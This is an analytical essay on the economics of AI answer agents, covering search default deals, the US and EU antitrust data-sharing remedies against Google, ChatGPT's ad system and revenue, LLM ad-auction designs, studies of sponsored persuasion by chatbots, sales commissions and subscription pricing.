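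At that rate, if the example user made all their searches in Safari, Apple would get $3.24 of the $9. An answer agent that earned the same $9 and gave Apple the same share would keep $5.76, a dollar less than it would cost to answer the 200 questions with a small model at list prices. ChatGPT found a very large audience without buying the default position in Safari, but a smaller company may not manage that.

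In August 2024, the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally maintained its monopolies in search and search text ads. The court still let Google's payments to other companies continue. Judge Amit Mehta explained in the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that he had rejected a ban because he expected it to harm other companies. Mozilla, for example, gets most of its income from Google.

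The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) limits default deals to one year and requires Google to leave Apple and browser makers free to promote rival search engines and AI products. A rival can now bid for the default position every year, but Google can still outbid it with the income from its existing searches. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government has asked the appeals court to stop Google from sharing its ad revenue in this way.

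### What the US judgment makes Google share

The US judgment also requires Google to help "qualified competitors", which must meet security standards, pose no risk to national security and show that they plan to invest and compete. Mehta included AI companies because chatbots now do much of what search engines do. He named OpenAI among the companies that should have no trouble renewing their status each year.

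Qualified competitors can get a list of the addresses in Google's index by paying only the extra cost to Google of supplying it. For each address, the list includes a spam score and the dates when Google first found and last fetched the page, but not the page itself or its popularity. Tech Policy Press argues that the list will save rivals little, because most of the expense is in choosing which pages to fetch, then fetching and indexing them. Rivals also get the list only once, so they cannot compare two versions to see how often Google returns to a page.

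They can also get, at least twice, the user data that Google uses in two of its ranking systems. But the court excluded the user data Google uses to train the AI models in its search products.

Live search results would help an answer agent more directly. Google must license them for five years, on terms at least as good as any other buyer gets. In the first year, a competitor may use them for up to 40% of its American queries, which would be 80 of the example user's 200. The limit then falls each year to push competitors to build their own indexes.

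Another restriction is that Google has to supply results only for queries from a competitor's human users, not for "synthetic queries." If the holidaymaker asks one question and the agent turns it into three searches, Google could argue that all three are synthetic because a program wrote them. If Google won that argument, the license would be much less useful to an answer agent than to a traditional search engine.

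Rivals were still waiting for these benefits in May 2026, when Mehta refused to suspend the data sharing during Google's appeal. He found that the sharing was too far off to do immediate harm, and he ordered the government to give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a suspension (MLex, 2026). In the autumn, Google complained that the government's detailed proposals went beyond the court's order (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). Both sides asked the appeals court to hear their arguments as early as 9 December 2026.

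### What the European Union makes Google share

The EU's Digital Markets Act required Google to share search data with rivals from March 2024, but hardly anyone bought what it offered. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) describes a file that Google released every quarter, with data averaging four and a half months old. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words within 13 months. This rule removed 90% to 100% of distinct queries, including the rare ones that rivals know least about.

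On 16 July 2026, the European Commission specified the search data Google must provide. Its *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists the queries people typed, the results they saw, each result's position and what users clicked. Google must remove names, rare words and other details that might identify someone, and group each user with at least 1,000 others who share their location, device type and language. Google can charge the cost of sharing the data plus a limited return, but in most cases it can't charge for what the data is worth to a rival.

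AI chatbots that search the web qualify for the data if they have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, pass a security audit, and either have two years of experience there or are new companies with more than €50 million in investment. Each company can receive the data for up to five years and may use it to improve its search service, but not to train general-purpose AI models or systematically copy Google's results.

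Google must start sharing in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). In late September 2026, Google challenged the order before the EU's General Court, arguing that it would weaken users' privacy and security. Google also asked the court to suspend the order during the case, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

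If the order stands, the data will help rivals decide which pages to index and how to rank them. But it will be at least a week old and will not include the pages. An answer agent will still need its own index, or a search service that charges for each call, to find today's price for a ski policy.

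## Advertisements and sales commissions inside AI answers

An answer from a small model costs about 3.4 cents at list prices, so an agent with free users needs another source of income. Advertisers already pay for search ads, and someone who asks an agent about ski insurance is as close to buying as someone who searches for it on Google. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026.

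### Who sees ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an ad test limited to logged-in adults on the Free tier and on Go, the cheapest paid tier. Go cost $8 a month, according to NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). Business customers and subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro tiers see no ads. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages.

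OpenAI doesn't show ads to people who say they are under 18 or whose accounts its software classifies as belonging to a minor. At launch it also kept ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics, although advertisers would have bid high for some of those topics.

### From a conversation to an ad

Suppose the holidaymaker asks ChatGPT to plan a week's skiing in Austria, and two messages later asks what happens if the resort closes for lack of snow. Neither message mentions insurance. A system that matched keywords in the latest message might miss the chance to show an insurer's ad, but OpenAI uses a language model to interpret what someone wants across several turns, as Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the process,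 which runs roughly as follows:

1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. It looks for ads whose embeddings are close to the conversation's. The search is approximate, which makes it fast but means it can miss a good match. A language model trained for the job also reads the chat and nominates ads.
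3. Separate checks assess whether each ad is eligible, how relevant it is and how likely people are to respond to it. Filters remove duplicates and ads that break a rule, target someone else or have used up their budget.
4. An auction picks the ad and sets its price. The language model has no say in either.
5. A last check drops the ad if it looks inappropriate or arrives too late.
6. The ad appears below the reply, with a neutral introduction written by a different model.

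Advertisers have less control over where their ads appear in ChatGPT than they do with an exact keyword on Google. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, they can supply "context hints" describing suitable conversations, topics or keywords, but these don't guarantee a place in any particular conversation. Alder might write "people planning a winter sports holiday", and the system would choose which conversations show its ad.

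OpenAI's auction, like Google's, uses second-price bidding and considers relevance as well as bids. Advertisers can pay for views or for clicks, and OpenAI recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. They can also ask the system to look for people likely to buy, but they usually still pay for each click rather than for each sale.

### How far the ad is from the answer

OpenAI runs its ad services, models and code separately from the system that writes replies. If the ad system fails, the user still gets an answer, but without an ad. The ad system receives information about the conversation, but the company says advertising does not influence the answer.

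This arrangement prevents the most direct kind of bias, in which the model recommends Alder's policy because Alder has paid, but it can't rule out a slower kind. OpenAI can see which sorts of conversation earn money, and it could use that information when deciding how to train the answer model. A model that often ended its replies by offering to compare products would create more places for ads, even if it had no access to the ads themselves. There is no evidence that OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to do this, but an outsider would find it hard to detect.

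In September 2026, OpenAI began testing a newer ad format called Sponsored Agents, which lets someone who clicks an ad talk to an agent that the business sponsors (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). The next month, OpenAI introduced picture ads (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). At first, these appear while ChatGPT is generating an image for the user (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026).

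### From launch to a $3 billion run rate

The business has grown quickly from nothing. The March figure below comes from EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*, and the August one from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave the last two figures at an event in early December, as EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports.

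| Date in 2026 | Run rate of ChatGPT ads | As a share of Google's 2025 search revenue |
|---|---|---|
| March | $100 million | 0.04% |
| 31 August | $1 billion | 0.4% |
| Before the holiday season | $2 billion | 0.9% |
| After Cyber Monday (30 November) | $3 billion | 1.3% |

Some of this growth came from opening the service to more advertisers. In May, OpenAI launched a tool that lets American businesses buy ads without a salesperson, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in the autumn.

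The $3 billion figure is the least reliable of the four. Shops spend heavily on ads around Cyber Monday, and scaling that period up to a full year assumes they spend at that rate all year. The $2 billion figure is a better guide to what the business would earn in an ordinary month, at least until January and February results are available.

Run rates are also a poor guide to revenue for 2026 as a whole. Even if the rate stayed at its Cyber Monday level of $3 billion through December, ChatGPT ads would bring in about $0.9 billion over the year, assuming the rate rose in a straight line between the dates in the table. That is well short of the $2.5 billion OpenAI said in April that it expected, according to The Daily Upside.

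Google's search revenue in 2025 was $224.5 billion, or $3 billion about every five days.

### What ChatGPT earns per user and per question

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so $3 billion a year is $2.50 per user, or 21 cents a month. The example user brings an ad-funded search engine about $9 a month. The comparison is a little unfair, because many ChatGPT users pay for a tier without ads, are too young to be shown them, or live in countries where the ads have only just started.

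The ad income also looks small compared with the cost of answering. OpenAI's claim to a fifth of Google's search volume would mean that ChatGPT handles about a trillion search-like questions a year. At that volume, $3 billion comes to 0.3 cents per question, less than a tenth of the 3.4 cents that a small model's answer costs at list prices. The income per search-like question is even lower if some of the ad money comes from other conversations, but OpenAI's own costs are probably well below list prices.

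Prices per ad have not been the main source of growth. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports that an advertising firm offered selected buyers 1,000 views for as little as $15 in March, a quarter of the launch rate. That implies a launch price of $60, so income per view could have fallen from 6 cents to 1.5 cents within two months. OpenAI added bidding by the click in May (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026), and by the end of August most campaigns were billed by the click or aimed for a result such as a sale.

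At $4 a click, one ad below a shopping answer would need a click rate of 5.5% to earn the 22 cents that Google gets from a typical search with ads. That rate would be hard to reach when the answer may already have named three suitable products. OpenAI also has ad space it can't fill. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* describes agreements with two companies whose software lets more advertisers bid for it. More bidders should help, but surplus ad space tends to keep prices low.

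OpenAI's long-term goal is much larger. It has promised $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030, according to *Again, What About the AI Ads?* (Battelle, 2026). That would be about $7 a month from each of today's 1.2 billion users, not far below what the example user earns for Google. Battelle, who wrote a history of Google's early years, doubts that the goal fits OpenAI's other plans. In July 2026 the company launched a product for office work in which chat plays a smaller part, and he asks where the ads would go in a paid product like that.

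### Whether the ads work for advertisers

Advertisers disagree about what they get for their money. In August 2026, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported that ads drew clicks at a reasonable rate, but that problems began after the click. Later that month, a few days before OpenAI announced its billion-dollar run rate, advertising agencies complained on LinkedIn that they saw no results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

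These complaints are consistent with how the system matches ads, because someone who clicks an insurer's ad while planning a ski trip may be weeks away from buying a policy.

OpenAI responds with success stories. One online shop made $3 in sales for each $1 it spent on ads over 28 days. Whether that is profitable depends on the shop's margin. If it keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, it gets back 90 cents for every dollar of advertising. WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less per new customer than its average for paid search, according to a company that credits sales to ads. Counts made this way can include people who would have signed up anyway.

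Experiments can remove those people from the count by showing ads in some regions and not in others, then comparing sales. OpenAI is working with three measurement firms on such tests. One firm, WorkMagic, found a statistically significant rise in sales for the wellness brand Dose, with new customers making 67% of the extra purchases. This is better evidence than click counts, but OpenAI chose which examples to publicize, and one brand's result is a poor guide to results for the other 100,000 advertisers.

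Growth from 20,000 to 100,000 advertisers in a few months is stronger evidence of interest than of results, because many companies try a new advertising medium with a small experimental budget and drop it if it doesn't pay. Continued spending will be a better test of whether the ads work.

### Google's ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode

Google can put ads around its AI answers without finding new advertisers. It began showing ads in AI Overviews on phones in the United States in October 2024, and extended them to computers in May 2025, when it also started testing ads in AI Mode. Ads can appear above, below or inside an overview, with a "Sponsored" label. Advertisers could not buy space inside an overview separately. Google chose ads from their existing search and shopping campaigns, based on both the query and the text of the overview.

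If the holidaymaker searches for "what to do if there's no snow in Austria", the query contains nothing that an insurer would normally bid on. But the overview may mention policies that cover closed slopes, and Google can then show Alder's ad beside that part of the answer. Google can therefore sell ads on searches that used to carry none. Counting only the lost ad places would leave out this possible gain from AI answers.

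AI Mode can target ads more precisely because the conversation continues, and Google is now adding ads to later turns in the US. The holidaymaker's first question, about resorts for beginners, might bring up a hotel ad. By the third question, Google knows the dates, the country and the number of children, so an insurer can bid on a much better description of the customer than the search term "ski insurance" provides.

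A conversation with several turns also makes it harder to tell which ad caused a sale. If the holidaymaker sees Alder's ad in the second turn and Birch's in the fifth, then searches for Alder on Google the next day and buys from it, the brand search may get the credit. Advertisers will bid too little for ads in early turns if they credit only the last click.

Google also started a pilot called Direct Offers in January 2026 that lets shops offer discounts to people in AI Mode who seem ready to buy. Because the ad contains something the answer doesn't, people are more likely to click it. In the same month, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its separate Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). Google had little reason to hurry, since AI Mode earned less per question than ordinary search.

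### Perplexity's trial

Perplexity, whose main product is an answer agent, tried ads before OpenAI did and later dropped them. In November 2024 it began selling sponsored follow-up questions in the United States. A job site, for example, could pay for one of the questions suggested below an answer about changing careers. If the user clicked it, Perplexity's own model wrote the answer, and the advertiser could not edit it.

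Perplexity stopped taking new advertisers in October 2025. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that it was phasing ads out because its executives thought they would make people doubt the answers. Perplexity had subscription revenue, and far fewer users to offer advertisers than ChatGPT or Google, so risking users' trust for ad revenue made less sense for it than it would for either of them. Its withdrawal is therefore better evidence about small agents than about advertising in AI answers generally.

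### An auction for a place in the text

ChatGPT and Google mostly keep ads outside the sentences of the answer, so they can use much the same auction as before. An agent could instead mention the advertiser in the answer. Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues (2024) designed an auction for this in *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation*. The auction divides the answer into segments, such as paragraphs, and sells a place in each.

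Advertisers bid an amount per click, as they do in search. For each paragraph of the answer, the auction multiplies each bid by a relevance score, which stands for the expected click rate, and then by a random factor. The advertiser with the highest result wins, and the model receives the winner's ad along with the instructions for writing that paragraph. With the right kind of random factor, each advertiser's chance of winning is proportional to its bid times its click rate. A strong second bidder therefore gets a fair share of the paragraphs instead of none.

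Here are the three insurers from the earlier auction, with invented random factors for one paragraph:

| Insurer | Bid × click rate | Chance of winning | Random factor | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 20 cents | 41.7% | 0.8 | 16.0 |
| Birch | 18 cents | 37.5% | 1.2 | 21.6 |
| Cedar | 10 cents | 20.8% | 1.5 | 15.0 |

Birch wins this time, and the model might write, "For a family trip, Birch (sponsored) offers a policy that covers closed slopes." If someone clicks, Birch pays the lowest bid that would still have won with the same random factors. It needed a score of 16, so it pays 16 ÷ (3% × 1.2) = 444 cents, or $4.44 per click, which is less than its $6.00 bid.

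Birch can't lower that price by bidding less. A bid of $5.00 would still win and cost $4.44, but a bid of $4.00 would lose a click worth $6.00 to Birch. Bidding more than $6.00 could only win extra clicks that cost more than they are worth. Honest bidding is therefore the best strategy for one paragraph with one ad.

With several ranked slots, Google's kind of auction doesn't have this property, because an advertiser can gain by dropping to a cheaper slot. Economists know how to restore it by having the search engine charge each advertiser for the clicks that the others lose because of its presence. To calculate that charge, the engine needs only the bids and the expected clicks in each slot, and there are just a few slots.

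An AI answer has no fixed ad slots, and its wording affects how much a place in it is worth. Suppose Alder wins a paragraph because of its 5% click rate, and the model writes that Alder covers off-piste skiing "but pays out less than most". The click rate might fall to 2%. Alder's bid would then be worth 8 cents per showing, less than Cedar's 10, so Cedar should have won. The auction can't account for this unless the model drafts the paragraph for each candidate before the winner is chosen.

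Advertisers may also care about parts of the text that don't affect clicks. Alder might pay to keep a criticism out, or to avoid sharing a paragraph with Birch. Alder can't express these preferences through a single bid per click, and it has reason to exaggerate them if asked. If the auction sells several paragraphs and the winner of one can't bid on later ones, Birch may also do better by losing the first on purpose and facing weaker competition for the second.

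Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) allow for richer preferences in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*. Each advertiser has its own language model, which represents the text that advertiser wants, and the auction combines the models one token at a time. If Alder's model gives the word "Alder" an 80% chance of coming next, Birch's model gives it 10%, and Alder bids twice as much as Birch, a weighted average gives (2 × 80% + 10%) ÷ 3, or about 57%. The researchers worked out which ways of combining the models ensure that a higher bid moves the text towards what the advertiser wants, which is necessary for setting prices that make honest bidding worthwhile.

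But if Alder can choose its model, it can bid honestly and still skew the answer. A model that always output the word "Alder" would raise that word's chance of appearing to 70% with the same bid.

In *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024), Soumalias, Curry and Seuken proposed generating several candidate replies and choosing among them, with payments designed so that advertisers do best by truthfully reporting what each reply is worth to them. The extra computing could be affordable. With GPT-5.6 Luna, writing ten drafts of a 500-token answer would cost 0.6 cents if the agent could reuse what it had read. It is harder to estimate how much an answer agent's reputation would suffer once advertisers could pay for its wording.

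### Whether people notice ads, and follow them

In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues tested how people react to ads inside chatbot answers. They gave each of 179 people one of three chatbots: one without ads, one that worked unlabeled, personalized product mentions into its replies, and one that labeled them. Participants had trouble spotting the ads and rated the replies with unlabeled ads more highly. When participants learned about the ads, they found the ads manipulative, intrusive and less trustworthy.

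Users might object to hidden ads if they learned about them from a newspaper. An AI company that looked only at user ratings would miss this risk and conclude from these results that the ads are harmless, or even welcome.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had 2,012 people pick a book to receive, using either a conventional search engine or a chatbot. They randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored. Of the people using search, which gave sponsored books better positions, 22.4% picked one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot told to promote them. Most participants didn't notice that the chatbot was steering them, and a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference.

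Someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The search positions therefore influenced hardly anyone, while the chatbot influenced about two people in five. The effect may be smaller for a dishwasher or an insurance policy, where a bad choice costs money, than for a free book.

Neither experiment tested ads like those ChatGPT places under its answers. OpenAI says its answer model doesn't promote anyone, whereas the promotion in the book experiment came from the chatbot's own arguments. Sponsored Agents are closer to what Salvi and colleagues tested, because the user talks to a model that works for the seller. The user at least has to click an ad first, but the "Sponsored" label's failure in the experiment suggests that knowing who is paying may not protect people much.

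### The dispute over ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI mainly argues that ads pay for access. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, most will never pay for it, and the free tier costs a lot to run. It also argues that ads in ChatGPT can be more useful to people because they explain their aims and limits in more detail than they would to a search engine. Advertisers get only totals, such as views and clicks, and users can turn off personalization or delete their ad data.

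In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its ad pilot had no effect on its measures of trust and that few people dismissed the ads. These results are plausible for the pilot's ads, which appeared in labeled boxes below the answers. They would be weaker evidence about Sponsored Agents, because people who don't notice that a chatbot is steering them have no reason to report less trust.

Critics mostly worry about what comes later. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, found the first ads harmless enough and compared them to the modest beginnings of advertising on Google and Facebook. He objected to the small print, in which OpenAI reserved the right to "support additional formats, objectives and buying models" despite promising that ads would not affect answers. OpenAI can also still use chats to target ads itself, even if it keeps them private from advertisers.

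NYU Stern points to OpenAI's change of mind about ads. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". By January 2026, when OpenAI announced the test, leaked documents showed a projected loss of $14 billion for the year. OpenAI changed its position under financial pressure and could do so again. That pressure remains, because ads will bring in perhaps 2–3% of the $35 billion in revenue that the company projects for 2026.

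Brin and Page made a similar prediction about search engines in 1998, and Google then spent more than two decades selling ads without selling places in its unpaid results. This is the best argument that ads can stay separate from answers. But anyone could look for bias in a search ranking by comparing it with another search engine's. ChatGPT's answers vary between attempts and draw on earlier conversations, so a bias that affected one answer in twenty would be much harder to find. Anthropic has avoided the question by refusing to put ads in Claude.

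### Commissions on sales

A shop can also pay an agent after a sale. Websites that recommend products have earned commissions this way for years through affiliate links, which let the shop see where a buyer came from. An agent can use the same kind of links, or complete the purchase in the chat and keep a percentage.

OpenAI tried the second approach in September 2025 with Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from sellers on Etsy without leaving ChatGPT. Buyers paid nothing extra, and sellers paid a fee on each completed purchase. In January 2026 Shopify, whose software runs millions of online shops, told its merchants that the fee would be 4%.

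Few shops joined the service. In March 2026 OpenAI cut it back, saying it would let merchants use their own checkouts and concentrate on helping people find products. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, told *Wired* that people who could buy inside ChatGPT did so at a third of the rate of those who clicked through to Walmart's site. A shop's own checkout has the customer's address, delivery times and loyalty points, and lets people add a second item to the basket.

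Losing the checkout makes the commission harder to collect, though not impossible. If the sale happens on the shop's site, the agent depends on the shop to report it. If someone reads a recommendation on a phone and orders from a laptop the next day, the shop may not credit the agent with the sale. Shops can also refuse to deal with agents. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 to stop the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser from shopping on Amazon for users.

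In January 2026, Google announced its own system for buying inside AI Mode and Gemini, in which the shop remains the seller. The system can be worthwhile for Google even without a commission, because advertisers can afford to bid more for each click if more of the people who click end up buying.

At a 4% commission, the example user would have to buy quite a lot through an agent:

| Monthly amount to cover | Purchases needed at 4% |
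|---|---|
| 200 answers with Luna: $6.76 | $169 |
| What the user brings an ad-funded search engine: $9 | $225 |
| Luna, with Fable 5.2 for the 40 shopping questions: $12.53 | $313 |
| Rough estimate of an American user's ad revenue: $22 | $550 |

The commission on a $600 dishwasher would be $24, enough to pay for three and a half months of answers from the small model. But people seldom buy dishwashers, and if they return one, the agent would normally lose its commission. Commissions suit purchases that are expensive, easy to complete online and worth researching, such as appliances, flights, hotels and insurance. A restaurant or dentist could pay the agent for a booking. Groceries are a poor fit even though people buy them often, because shoppers rarely need advice and the shops keep only a few cents of each dollar.

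When an agent charges for sales instead of clicks, it takes on the advertiser's risk that a visitor won't buy. An insurer that pays $3.60 for a click loses that money if the visitor leaves, but with a commission it pays only when it gains a customer. This could attract the small businesses that got nothing from their ChatGPT ads. However, the agent earns nothing when a good answer persuades someone to keep an old dishwasher instead of buying a new one.

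Commissions also create an incentive to recommend the wrong machine. At 4%, the agent earns $24 from the $600 model and $18 from one at $450. The difference is larger if one shop pays 8% and another pays 3%. OpenAI said the fee did not affect how Instant Checkout products ranked in ChatGPT's results. Users cannot easily check this, and the book experiment suggests that many people would follow a biased recommendation without noticing.

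Commissions can't pay directly for news, directions or an explanation of the Thirty Years' War. Answering the example user's 160 non-shopping questions with Luna costs $5.41 a month. An agent funded only by a 4% commission would have to earn it on $135 of that user's purchases each month to cover those answers.

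## Subscriptions as the replacement for advertising

A subscription lets a provider charge for every answer, including those that earn nothing from ads or commissions. Users usually pay a flat monthly fee, which changes which users and answers are profitable.

### What a flat fee rewards

An ad-funded search engine earns more when people make more of the searches that advertisers want. Under a flat fee, each extra question adds cost but no revenue, so the most profitable subscribers are satisfied enough to renew but ask few questions. The company gains if its first answer is good enough that the subscriber doesn't need to ask again, and it has no reason to prefer Alder's ski policy to Birch's. But it also saves money if the agent reads four policies instead of eight, or uses a small model where a leading one would do better. Subscribers would find it hard to notice either.

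Kagi, a search engine without ads, ran into the problem of heavy users early because it charged $10 a month for unlimited searches. In March 2023 it said each search cost it 1.25 cents and its average member made 700 searches a month. That comes to $8.75, which left $1.25 for staff and free trials, and anyone who made more than 800 searches a month cost more than they paid. The company said it was losing money on most accounts, while the few people who searched less subsidized everyone else.

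Kagi responded by limiting the $10 plan to 700 searches, charging 1.5 cents for each extra one, and raising the price of unlimited searches to $25. Members disliked having to count their searches. Later in 2023, after finding cheaper sources of search results, Kagi brought back unlimited searches for $10. It has since limited its translation service as well, ending unrestricted free use because growth had made the service much more expensive to run. It now offers a small free allowance and an $8 plan (Kagi, 2026).

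A single subscription price is hard to set because some people search much more than others. According to SparkToro figures quoted by the investor Tunguz, 34% of Americans who search make 84% of the searches, another 22% make 11%, and the remaining 44% make 5%. Suppose an answer agent's users differ in the same way, and the average user asks 200 questions, which cost $6.76 in total to answer with the small model GPT-5.6 Luna.

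| Users | Share of users | Average monthly cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 34% | $16.70 |
| Moderate | 22% | $3.38 |
| Light | 44% | $0.77 |

A fee of $6.76 would cover the total cost if everyone subscribed. But light users would pay almost nine times what they cost to serve, and many would leave. Without the light users, the break-even fee rises to $11.47, and if moderate users also leave, it rises to $16.70. Economists call this adverse selection. Companies limit it with usage caps and several price tiers, and some light users will stay because a few good answers a month are worth the fee to them.

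Another difficulty for a company that sells both ads and subscriptions is that the people who can most easily afford a subscription are often the ones advertisers most want to reach. For example, 100 users might bring in $900 a month from ads, with ten well-off users accounting for $400 of it. If those ten switch to an ad-free plan at $20 a month, the company gains $200 in fees and loses $400 in advertising. Its average ad revenue per ad-supported user falls from $9 to $5.56. OpenAI faces this problem with its ad-free Plus and Pro plans.

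### Neeva and Kagi

Neeva was the best-known attempt to sell web search to the general public. Its co-founder, Sridhar Ramaswamy, ran Google's advertising products until 2018 and later wrote that he had come to believe ads detract from a good search experience (Ramaswamy, 2020). Neeva launched in the United States in June 2021 at $4.95 a month and added a free basic plan in 2022, according to Search Engine Land's *Neeva is shutting down its ads-free search engine*. In January 2023 it began answering questions with AI summaries and citations, before Microsoft and Google did. Four months later it announced it would close its search engine.

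Price does not seem to have been the main obstacle. ArnoldIT's *How about That Subscription Web Search Model?* (2022) gives Ramaswamy's figure that a third of the people who took the free trial had subscribed. In their closing announcement, Neeva's founders wrote that persuading people to pay had been easier than getting them to try a new search engine. Changing a browser's default search engine took too many steps, and many people didn't know the difference between a browser and a search engine.

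The one-third figure overstates the product's appeal, because only people already curious about paid search would have started a trial. The founders also had a motive to blame browser settings rather than their own work. Still, Google was paying more than $26 billion a year to be the default search engine, which suggests that defaults matter a great deal. Neeva, which had fewer than 50 employees according to SiliconANGLE's *Google search competitor Neeva shuts down to focus on enterprise* (2023), could not have matched those payments.

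Kagi has survived by serving a small group of enthusiasts. It buys results from larger search engines and reranks them, so it doesn't have to pay for a full index. Kagi's *Pricing* lists 300 searches a month for $5, unlimited searches for $10, and unlimited searches with more advanced AI models for $25. In December 2025 Kagi reported 62,191 members, who had made 1,063,200 queries in the past day. Each member averaged about 17 queries a day, or 520 a month, four times the average American's use of Google. By November 2026 Kagi had more than 75,000 paying members. If each paid $10 a month, they would bring in about $9 million a year, enough for a small company but a tiny fraction of what search ads earn.

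The example user's 200 searches would fit within Kagi's $5 plan, but 200 full answers would cost $6.76 even with the small model. An answer agent therefore has to charge more than a paid search engine or set tighter limits.

### What search is worth, and what people pay for it

People value search at far more than these prices. The economists Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers estimated in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019) that the median American would need to be paid $17,530 to go without all search engines for a year. Unlimited search on Kagi costs $120 a year, and very few people subscribe.

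The two amounts measure different things. Losing every search engine would make many jobs difficult, so people would ask for a lot of money to accept it. Someone who doesn't buy Kagi still has Google, so they would pay only for the difference between the two, perhaps fewer ads and somewhat better results. Income also limits what people can spend, but not how much they can ask for. Few people have considered a year without search, so the $17,530 is probably not very precise, but even a tenth of it would be 15 times the price of Kagi.

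In Marketplace's *The founder of a new ad-free search engine bets people will pay* (2021), Ramaswamy compared paid search to tap water, which people are happy to pay for because it is good and cheap. But households don't have a free alternative to tap water, as they do to paid search. He also argued that users already pay for search indirectly, because advertisers recover their spending through prices. That may well be true, but subscribing to a search engine such as Kagi doesn't lower the prices a user pays for advertised goods.

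Kagi has made a similar case on its site, saying that ad-funded search engines make almost $300 a year from each user, according to 404 Media's *Friendship Ended With Google, Now Kagi Is My Best Friend*. That is close to the rough estimate of $22 a month ($264 a year) for the example user in the United States. An American who pays Kagi $120 a year therefore pays less than half of what advertisers might pay Google for the same person. If most users switched to a subscription at that price, search engines would have much less revenue.

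### How many chatbot users pay

ChatGPT has sold far more subscriptions than any search engine. In December 2026 OpenAI reported more than 100 million paying subscribers. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026) cites a much lower outside estimate from 2025.

| Date | Paying subscribers | Weekly users | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (outside estimate) | 11 million | 800 million | 1.4% |
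| February 2026 | Over 50 million consumers | Over 900 million | about 5.6% |
| December 2026 | Over 100 million, including businesses | 1.2 billion | about 8% |

The number of individuals who pay for ChatGPT may not have doubled since February. Faisal (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that the newer total includes business plans and the older one didn't. OpenAI has not published the split between individual and business subscribers. An employer's decision to buy ChatGPT for its programmers is weak evidence of whether a holidaymaker would pay to have insurance policies compared.

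Some of these subscribers are on the Go plan and still see ads, so the share who pay specifically for ad-free answers must be below 8%.

Figures for other chatbots are sparse. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla say that a similarly large majority of Claude, Perplexity and Copilot users are free users, but don't give separate figures. Between 11% and 19% of participants in their experiments paid for an AI chatbot, but these participants came from an online research panel and probably use such tools more than most people do.

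If 100 million of a billion users each paid only $5 a month, subscriptions would bring in $6 billion a year, twice the run rate that ChatGPT's ads reached after Cyber Monday.

### How many would have to pay

The share of users who must subscribe depends on three amounts: the price, the cost of serving a subscriber and the cost of serving a free user. Each subscriber's fee first covers that subscriber's own answers, and the rest pays for other people's. The break-even share is:

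share who must pay = cost of a free user ÷ (price − cost of a subscriber + cost of a free user)

If everyone asks 200 questions a month, like the example user, and Luna answers all of them, the company needs $6.76 per user each month to break even. That would require 34% of users to subscribe at $20 a month (6.76 ÷ 20), or 85% at Go's price of $8.

Subscribers will expect something better for their money, though. If they get the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, for their 40 shopping questions, each subscriber costs $12.53 a month to serve, which leaves $7.47 of the subscription fee to pay for free users.

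| Subscribers pay $20 and get the leading model for shopping | Share who must pay |
|---|---|
| Free users ask 200 questions, at list prices | 48% |
| Free users ask 200 questions, at half of list prices | 20% |
| Free users ask 50 questions, at list prices | 18% |
| Free users ask 20 questions, at list prices | 8% |

If the same share of its users paid as ChatGPT's do now, a company that bought models and searches at list prices could give each free user about 20 answers a month. OpenAI can afford to give more because it runs its own models, and because many free users ask few questions or don't need a web search. These percentages cover only the cost of answering, so the share of users who need to pay would be higher in practice.

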